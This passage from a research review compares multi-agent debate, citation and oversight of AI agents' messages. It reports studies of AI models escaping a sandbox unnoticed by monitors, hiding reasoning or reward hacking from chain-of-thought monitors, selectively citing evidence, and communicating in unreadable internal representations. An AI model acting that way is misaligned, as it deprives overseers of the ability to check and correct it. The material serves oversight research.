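| GPT-4o alone | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Vote of three GPT-4o agents | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| Two GPT-4o agents cooperating | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| Debate with a GPT-4o moderator | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B alone | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Debate, moderator with the first stage of training | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
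| Debate, moderator with both stages of training | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

Debate without special training beat a single agent by 11.6 points when both had the fact-checkers' evidence. But it beat two cooperating agents by only 0.6 points, or three claims, so arguing opposite sides added almost nothing beyond the benefit of a second agent's reading. The debaters were copies of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which makes this result somewhat more favourable to debate.

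The trained debate system did best in every column, but its moderator had more training than the single agent. The moderator first learned to imitate correct verdicts, much as the single agent had, and then learned to prefer corrected verdicts to its own earlier mistakes. With only the first stage of training, debate beat the single agent by 0.8 points on the fact-checkers' evidence but trailed it by 3 points when a program had found the evidence. Most of debate's lead therefore came from the second stage, and a single agent might have gained from similar training.

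Another reason for caution is that the fully trained system's lead over the trained single agent was largest, at 7.4 points, when neither had any evidence (last column). Better use of citations can't explain that lead. The moderator may have relied on what the models remembered, or it may have learned which verdicts were common. A system that always answered "refuted" would score roughly 60% on AVeriTeC, because about that share of its claims are false.

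Debate can help more when the agents search different sources. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one GPT-4o-mini agent searched Wikipedia and another searched the web. Both could rewrite their searches after reading each other's answers. They averaged 71.0% on four sets of factual claims. Two agents averaged 63.3% when both searched Wikipedia, 62.9% when both searched the web, and 51.8% when neither searched.

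Beating the paper's single agent shows little about debate, because that agent had only the Wikipedia search and scored 44.0%, below the 47.0% that GPT-4o-mini scored without any tools. The gain of about 8 points from giving two agents different tools is more useful, since it suggests that they found evidence each would have missed alone.

Jeong and colleagues also tested an automatic check of whether answers followed from their sources. A model split each answer into statements and counted how many the retrieved documents supported. If fewer than 70% were supported, or the answer strayed from the question, the agents continued to search and debate. The check raised accuracy on all four sets, by up to 4.5 points (nine questions out of 200). But a failed check also led to more searching, so some of the gain may have come from new evidence.

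### When more agents read the same documents

Two studies from 2026 tested more closely whether extra agents help when no agent can find new evidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether supplied evidence supported a claim. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as an expert in the subject. Each copy answered, read the others' arguments and revised its answer once.

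The panel did between 8.5 points better and 4.4 points worse than a single agent across six sets of claims. These differences don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single agent was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini as the single agent, the panel did slightly worse than the single agent on the set where it had gained the most.

In the panel's second round, the median argument scored 0.068 on a scale where 0 means that an argument only repeats what the agents have already written. The average correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.67, which makes the three agents worth about 1.3 independent voters. On 49 of 120 test claims, the panel was wrong with the original instructions and with all seven alternatives that Ji tried. The evidence supported 40 of those 49 claims, but the panel rejected them, so a panel that doubts everything can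 reject true claims along with false ones.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether quotations help when the evidence is fixed. For each claim, they prepared one packet that mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims. Their quotation procedure is called a Tribunal.

1. Two agents select quotations for or against the claim.
2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the packet.
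3. Another agent, the auditor, decides what each quotation establishes without knowing which side selected it for what purpose.
4. A program derives a verdict from the quotations on which the auditor and the selecting agent agree. If there are none, it gives no verdict.

The table compares this with a single reading and with a vote among five readings by the same model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
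|---|---|---|
| One reading | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One reading, replaced whenever the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal alone did worst because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which a single reading had judged correctly. When it did decide, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single reading's definite verdicts. Letting it overrule the single reading corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 7 right ones wrong. Voting across five readings corrected 17 and also made 7 wrong, so the quotations improved accuracy no more than reading the packet five times did.

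The choice of model for the auditor mattered more than the choice of model for the agents that selected the quotations. Using a larger model to select quotations changed whether the verdict was right on only 8% to 10% of claims, about as many as shuffling the passages did for a single reading. Using the larger model as the auditor changed whether it was right on about 20% of claims. The larger auditor accepted fewer quotations as support but was no more reliable. A citation's effect may therefore depend more on how strictly the receiver reads it than on who chose it.

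A strict check can also block good evidence, as it did for the claim about Kenyan tourism. In one version of the Tribunal, both selecting agents quoted all three figures, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the program required the claim to mention any time period used in a numerical comparison. This claim mentioned none, so the program rejected the quotations and gave no verdict, although three different models had each correctly refuted the claim after a single reading.

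### How genuine citations mislead

Fabricated quotations are the easiest failure to catch if the receiver has the source text. In the Tribunal, the auditor dismissed 129 of the 388 findings that the smaller model proposed because the quotations, though genuine, neither supported nor refuted the claim.

The auditor sometimes accepted an irrelevant quotation. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages about other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both selecting agents quoted a passage that named the source of a different statement as "A prank website called React 365". The auditor accepted this as proof that the vegan claim was false, although the quotation's only connection to the claim was the number 365.

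The smaller model's Tribunal still reached 38 verdicts in this test, and 28 of them were correct. Some of the leftover passages may have been relevant by chance. But a correct verdict with a genuine quotation doesn't show that the quotation justifies the verdict.

A source can also be relevant but out of date. He et al. describe a system that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in cities, citing a figure of 36% from 2008. The system had also found a more recent source that confirmed the 52%. Comparing the citation with the wording of its source would not reveal this error, so the receiver also needs to check the date and look for newer evidence.

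Selective citation is harder to detect because nothing in the message is false. Suppose seven of ten reliable articles support one answer and an agent cites only the other three. The receiver can open all three, confirm every quotation and still reach the wrong conclusion. To learn about the other seven, it has to search for itself or hear from an agent with a reason to cite them. In the hiring experiment by Mansuri and colleagues, reasoning models often shared only the findings that favoured their own choice.

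Assigning agents to opposite sides can reveal facts that each would omit. One of the AVeriTeC claims was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. The agent defending the claim cited parliament's rejection of an amendment that would have required this care. The opposing agent pointed out that the law already required it and that parliament had rejected the amendment as redundant. The moderator correctly rejected the claim. He et al. chose this case to illustrate their method, so we can't infer from it how often debate exposes an omission.

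An agent that never opens a citation gets no more protection from it than from a claim that a source exists. The citation may even do harm by making a false claim look well supported. The agents in Batra and colleagues' experiment trusted a peer's stated record that they could not check, and they might trust unopened sources too.

Opening a few citations at random is better for exposing a careless sender over many messages than for protecting a single answer. If one of the five citations in a message is fabricated, a receiver that opens one at random has a 20% chance of finding the fabrication. If the sender fabricates one of five citations in each of ten messages and the receiver opens one per message, the chance of finding at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

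An agent can't always cite a document. For an arithmetic problem, it can show its working instead, but an agent that only remembers a fact has nothing comparable to share unless it can look the fact up. For a moral question, a source can establish the relevant facts or what other people think, but not which answer is right.

### Testing citation alone

Only one experiment in this section, in which Chen and colleagues removed verified quotations, changes the citations alone. The others also change things such as the available documents, the number of readings or the rule for reaching a verdict. The judge in Chen and colleagues' test already had the text, so the test doesn't show how citations affect peers that would otherwise have to search for the text.

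An experiment could test whether citations help by giving every receiver the same archive and search tool. The experimenters would write rationales for equal numbers of true and false claims and send each rationale in three versions: with no citation, with a link to the right passage, and with a link to an irrelevant one. Since every receiver would have the same archive, the correct link would only make the evidence easier to find.

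If receivers accepted false claims as often with the irrelevant link as with the right one, they would be responding to the presence of a citation, not its content. The experimenters should also record how often receivers open the links. They should count rejected true claims too, because a receiver that rejects every claim would never accept a false one.

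## What can an overseer learn from each kind of message?

Agents read each other's messages to answer a question. An overseer (a person or a program) reads them to decide whether to trust the group and when to step in, and to work out afterwards what went wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

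Peers and overseers don't always need the same message. An agent that has miscalculated may find its mistake just by reading a peer's different answer. If it then switches to that answer, an overseer who sees only the two agents' answers can't tell whether it recalculated or copied.

| Format | What an overseer can read | What it can check independently | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Who gave which answer, and who switched | Whether the answer is right, if the truth is known | Copied answers look like independent agreement |
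| Confidence | How sure each agent says it is | Calibration, on past questions with known answers | It can rise without new evidence |
| Rationale | The argument for an answer | Each step of the argument | The argument may not be why the agent chose the answer |
| Evidence citation | Which sources an agent relies on | Whether a source exists, is relevant and supports the claim | The agent may leave out opposing evidence |

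Some kinds of message take an overseer much longer to check than others. Suppose three agents answer a question and revise twice, which makes nine messages. Nine bare answers take seconds to read. Nine rationales of 200 words each take a person about 7.5 minutes, or 125 hours for 1,000 questions. If each message also cites two sources and each source takes three minutes to check, checking them adds 54 minutes per question. A human overseer can therefore follow every answer but check only a sample of the arguments and sources.

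### Predicting trouble from answers and confidences

A record of the agents' answers shows how a debate developed, even without their reasons. If three agents first answer Spain, Spain and Cuba, and all answer Spain a round later, the overseer knows that the lone dissenter switched to the majority's answer after one exchange. A program can compare this pattern with earlier debates and estimate whether the debate is about to go wrong.

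Pitre and colleagues built an early-warning model of this kind, using debates from the collection in which they had catalogued failures. After each round, it predicts whether one of three problems will begin in the next:

- Premature consensus, where the group agrees before properly checking the answer.
- Failed recovery after disagreement, where the agents never settle a dispute on its merits. The debate ends in a split, or one side prevails through numbers, confidence, authority or the other side's silence.
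- Failed recovery after an unknown, where an agent says it doesn't know and later either abstains again or copies an answer without discussing the evidence.

The model uses 40 features of the debate so far, such as the size of the majority, how many agents joined it, how many returned to an earlier answer, and how much more confident the majority is than the minority. It does not use the text of the messages. The features go into a random forest that combines the predictions of 300 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the features.

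Pitre and colleagues used 304 debates, in pairs on the same question. One debate in each pair ended with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. They trained the forest on all pairs except one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini acted as a judge. It read the question and all the messages up to that point, then predicted whether each problem would start in the next round.

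| | Premature consensus | Failed recovery after disagreement | Failed recovery after an unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems caught in time, early-warning model | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| Problems caught in time, judge | 46% | 33% | 63% |
| Warnings that were right, early-warning model | 60% | 52% | 88% |
| Warnings that were right, judge | 46% | 46% | 72% |
| Debates classified correctly, early-warning model | 66% | 58% | 89% |
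| Debates classified correctly, judge | 53% | 52% | 81% |
| Debates classified correctly by never warning | 56% | 55% | 69% |

Premature consensus occurred in 134 of the 304 debates. The early-warning model caught about 92 of these and gave about 62 false alarms, while the judge caught about 62 and gave about 72 false alarms. For the first two problems, an overseer who never warned would have classified more debates correctly than the judge did.

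The paper's introduction says its monitors achieve "very high recall", meaning they catch nearly all the problems. Catching 69% to 74% of them doesn't fit that description. A rule that warns whenever the agents disagree catches 97% of the cases of premature consensus, but only because it warns in about 290 of the 304 debates.

The forest's lead over the judge doesn't show that message text is useless to an overseer. The forest had learned from hundreds of labelled debates, while the judge, a small model from 2025, was given only short definitions. A fairer test would train two models on the same debates and give only one of them the text. The labels came from a language model, GPT-6 Luna, that had read the agents' full responses. So although the early-warning model can run without readable messages, Pitre and colleagues needed them to build it. When they had debates labelled twice for premature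 consensus, the two labels matched in 81% of cases, which limits how accurate any predictor could appear.

Much of the early-warning model's skill comes from information about which round it is. This is clearest from the AUROC, the probability that a moment just before a problem gets a higher warning score than a moment that isn't followed by one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On premature consensus, the model scored 0.75 and the judge 0.57, though the judge was at a disadvantage because it could answer only yes or no. A rule that warns from the second round onwards scored 0.33, so the reverse rule, which warns once, after the first round, would score 0.67. Problems tend to start as soon as agents have read each other's first answers.

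A simple formula that used the round number, whether the agents disagreed, and how many different answers they gave scored 0.70. The remaining features added only 0.05. For predicting failed recovery after an "unknown" answer, the early-warning model scored 0.96 and the formula 0.78, but a rule that warns whenever an agent abstains did about as well as the model. The rule caught 92% of these failures, and 74% of its warnings were right.

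A warning is also a poor guide to whether the final answer will be wrong. In these debates, all three problems were almost as common when the group reached the right answer as when it reached a wrong one. Pitre and colleagues had earlier found premature consensus far more often in failed debates than in successful ones, but they used different labelling instructions for each. The gap nearly disappeared when the same labeller judged both without knowing the outcome, which suggests that much of it came from the instructions or from differences in the questions. They also didn't test whether acting on a warning improves the group's answer.

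### What confidences add

The early-warning model uses confidences as well as answers, and the results don't show how much each contributes. Pitre and colleagues advise against relying on stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate, because their agents grew more confident even when they were wrong. Calibrating confidence separately for each round would correct for this if the rise is consistent.

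Token probabilities are an alternative to stated confidence. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether token probabilities reveal bad reasoning in debates between two agents, a Constructor and an Auditor, that scored work against a set of criteria. Another language model flagged critical failures in the reasoning. The token probabilities in each agent's reasoning identified its failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor.

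The same measurement can be fairly informative about one agent and only slightly informative about another. An overseer who applied the same threshold to both agents would trust the Auditor's number too much. The flags are a model's assessment of the reasoning, and the model may have missed some failures.

### A readable reason may not be the cause

A rationale seems to offer an overseer both an argument about the question and an explanation of the agent's decision. The overseer can check the argument without knowing anything about the agent. For example, if an agent writes that twice 140 is 280, the overseer can confirm it with a calculator.

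The explanation is much harder to check. Suppose an agent changes its answer from Spain to Cuba and writes that Spain had been a guess based on the surname. That is a sensible point, but the agent may have switched because both its peers said Cuba. An experimenter can test this by rerunning the exchange without the argument about surnames. If the agent switches just as often, the argument didn't cause the change. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. Agents' explanations may not always be faithful, since about half or more of their revisions in debate were found to be already decided before they reasoned.

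Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. A sound argument is enough to judge whether the answer is Cuba, even if it played no part in the agent's decision. But the overseer needs to know whether the agent responds to arguments or to majorities to predict how it will answer the next question.

Most current research on faithfulness is about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers or acts. The findings in the rest of this subsection and the next are about this reasoning, so they apply to messages between agents only by analogy. Messages are probably less faithful, because a model that can't solve a hard problem without writing out the steps has to write down some of its real reasoning, whereas an agent writing to a peer may have already finished reasoning.

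Reading a model's chain of thought is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring it can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) also recommends this monitoring, but warns that it would miss some misbehaviour and could become less useful as developers change how they build models.

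In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, by AISI's figures, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. A short or empty chain of thought therefore no longer implies that little reasoning took place, though this doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning when it does write it down.

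AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

A third test shows what an overseer loses by not reading a model's reasoning. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). The test used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught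 nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Either ability could make the text a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give them more control over their written reasoning.

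The last result differs from what OpenAI found in March 2026. Models then had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that control fell with more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. It would be risky to assume that a model is monitorable because an earlier one was, or because nobody has noticed a problem. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its reasoning than any current model, but the test that revealed this didn't exist when Google released the model.

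The link with text prediction is more worrying, because developers want models to predict text well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that as models have improved at prediction, they have consistently also become able to do more reasoning without writing it out, and asks companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. GPT-6 Astra has already caused a dispute over this. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, safety researchers say that it reasons less in visible text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, as a co-author of the 2025 paper, had asked developers to report such changes.

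If debating agents follow the same trend, an overseer will be less able to rely on stronger agents' rationales as explanations of how they reached their answers. The overseer can still check the rationales as arguments, because a derivation of 595 gems can be sound even if the agent didn't need it to reach that answer.

One advantage of messages between agents over a private chain of thought is that the overseer has exactly the text that the receiver read, whatever caused the sender to write it. The overseer can change the text, run the receiver again and see whether the receiver's answer changes, as Batra and colleagues did with four versions of a message. The text is therefore a good record of how agents influence each other, even if it is an unreliable record of what happens inside each of them.

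*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test for the reasoning of single models, which concern interventions, the process a model follows, and the properties of its output. In a debate, the corresponding questions would be whether an overseer can tell from the messages what made an agent switch answers, how it reached its answer, and whether the answer has an important feature, such as relying on an invented source. An overseer could do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single readability score would hide those differences.

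### Penalising what the reasoning contains

An overseer who finds evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning may want to train the model not to write such things. In October 2026, Google published figures on the possible effects of this training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives these figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) also covered the model's written reasoning. The table scales the first two measures to start at 100.

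| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Features associated with hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half, but the solutions suggest it had risen by about a quarter. If hacks rose in line with those features, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned would have grown from 11 to 46.

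In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning made the mentions disappear. With one small run of each kind, the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the direction is what we would expect, because a model can most easily avoid a penalty on words by not writing them, without changing anything else.

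Google's result concerns one model's reasoning, but a designer could easily do the same to messages between agents. A program that penalised agents for writing "I am just following the majority" might remove the sentence without making them less conformist. Rewards for wording carry the same risk. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their agents for using phrases such as "I agree", so an overseer who counted those phrases to measure how often the agents persuade each other would partly be measuring the effect of the reward.

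Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, meaning that knowing one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other. As a simplified example, suppose half of a model's responses are unsafe. Before reading the reasoning, an overseer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the next response will be safe. If the reasoning lets the overseer predict this correctly 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning carries 0.53 bits of information. If the reasoning looks the same before safe and unsafe responses, it carries no information about whether the response will be safe.

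The reward doesn't depend on whether a monitor approves of the reasoning, so making the reasoning look innocent doesn't increase the reward. Bakker and Anwar found that the method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been made harder to monitor.

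Mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether it caused the output. If a model stated its answer in the first line and then justified it, a reader could predict the answer perfectly even if the justification played no part in producing it. The mutual information reward could in principle be applied to messages in a debate, but the experiments covered only models working alone.

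### What a source trail leaves out

A source trail records which agent cited which source, and when. Unlike a rationale, it lets an overseer check a claim without trusting any of the agents. It can also show when agents whose agreement seems independent rely on the same source.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A source trail is especially useful for investigations. If a group of agents gives a wrong answer, an investigator can find the message where the false claim first appeared, see which agents repeated it and check whether any of them opened the source. If a publisher later withdraws an article, a program can list every earlier answer that relied on it. Neither is possible if the system records only the answers. The system also has to save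 a copy of each source, because a web page may change before someone investigates.

The trail covers only the evidence that an agent chose to send. An overseer can also look at a log of the agent's searches and the documents it opened, which a peer usually can't. If the agent opened ten articles and cited three, the log shows the other seven. A program can compare the opened and cited articles with very little compute and pass on only the uncited ones for someone to read. In the hiring experiment by Mansuri and colleagues, the researchers could tell that agents were sharing a one-sided selection of findings because they had written the findings and knew who held which. A complete log puts an overseer of real agents in a similar position.

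Most uncited documents will be harmless omissions, since a good researcher also discards irrelevant articles. Someone has to read the discarded document and compare it with the claim to tell whether an omission matters. The log also doesn't record searches the agent never tried or facts it remembers from training. An agent that looks only for articles supporting Cuba can cite every article it opens and still give a one-sided account.

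A citation also doesn't prove that the source influenced the agent. The agent may have settled on Cuba first and looked for a source afterwards. As with a rationale, the overseer can test this by removing the source, running the agent again and checking whether its answer changes. For many purposes the result doesn't matter, because a source that clearly supports the claim does so no matter when the agent found it. The result does matter if the overseer wants to know whether the agent would have noticed a source that contradicted the claim.

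### When agents stop exchanging text

All four formats are text, which is a slow and narrow channel for language models. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible token but passes on only one. Several researchers have therefore let agents exchange internal representations, the lists of numbers that models use in their calculations.

*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described an early version called CIPHER. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. At each step, CIPHER agents send an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability, instead of picking one token.

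Suppose, to simplify, that the embedding for Spain is (1, 0) and the embedding for Cuba is (0, 1). An agent that gives Spain a probability of 60% and Cuba 40% would usually write "Spain" in a text debate. With CIPHER, it sends (0.6, 0.4), so the receiver also learns how much probability the agent gave Cuba. Across five reasoning tasks, CIPHER beat debate in ordinary language by 0.5% to 5%.

An overseer can convert each average back into the nearest token, which here would be "Spain", but doing so removes the information that the method was meant to add. In a text debate, the agent could have given its peers and overseers much the same information by writing that it was 60% sure.

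Later methods send much more of the model's internal state. As a model reads, it stores a large set of numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce later tokens. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache into one that a different model can combine with its own. The receiver can then use the sender's processing of the question without waiting for it to write a message. This was about 3% to 5% more accurate than communicating in text and at least twice as fast on average.

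*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which also replaces written reasoning with internal representations. Each agent produces a series of these and passes them on through a shared memory, and only the last agent has to write an answer. The method needs no extra training. On nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, everyday knowledge and programming, it used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than text-based groups and ran about four times as fast. In the best case, accuracy rose by 14.6%.

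| | What agents send | Reported gain over text | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averages of token embeddings | 0.5% to 5% in accuracy | The nearest tokens, without the probabilities behind them |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translated key-value cache | About 3% to 5% in accuracy, at least twice the speed | The receiver's text |
| LatentMAS | Internal representations in a shared memory | Up to 14.6% in accuracy, about four times the speed | The last agent's answer |

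The time savings are large and easy to explain, since producing text one token at a time is slow. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because an overall score doesn't show whether agents corrected more errors or abandoned fewer right answers. A receiver that takes in more of the sender's internal state may also take in more of the sender's mistakes.

When agents exchange representations instead of text, an overseer can no longer check their arguments and sources. If the agents still state an answer and a confidence after every exchange, something like Pitre and colleagues' early-warning model could still work, because it doesn't take the messages as input. It would have to be retrained, since these agents may fail in different patterns, and the training labels would be hard to produce without readable messages. If only the last agent writes anything, the overseer also can't see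 which agents switched answers.

Storing the representations doesn't solve the problem, because a cache contains thousands of numbers per token that nobody can read directly. Interpretation tools, such as the lens Ni and Zou used, reveal only part of what the numbers represent.

A designer could ask each agent to send its representations to its peers and also write a summary for the overseer. The receiver would then act on the representations, while the overseer would read the summary. If the summary left out whatever changed the receiver's answer, the group would be just as accurate, so the results wouldn't reveal the omission. The overseer could test a summary by giving a receiver only that summary and checking whether it reaches the same answer. This brings back the extra computation of writing and reading text, at least for the exchanges the overseer tests.
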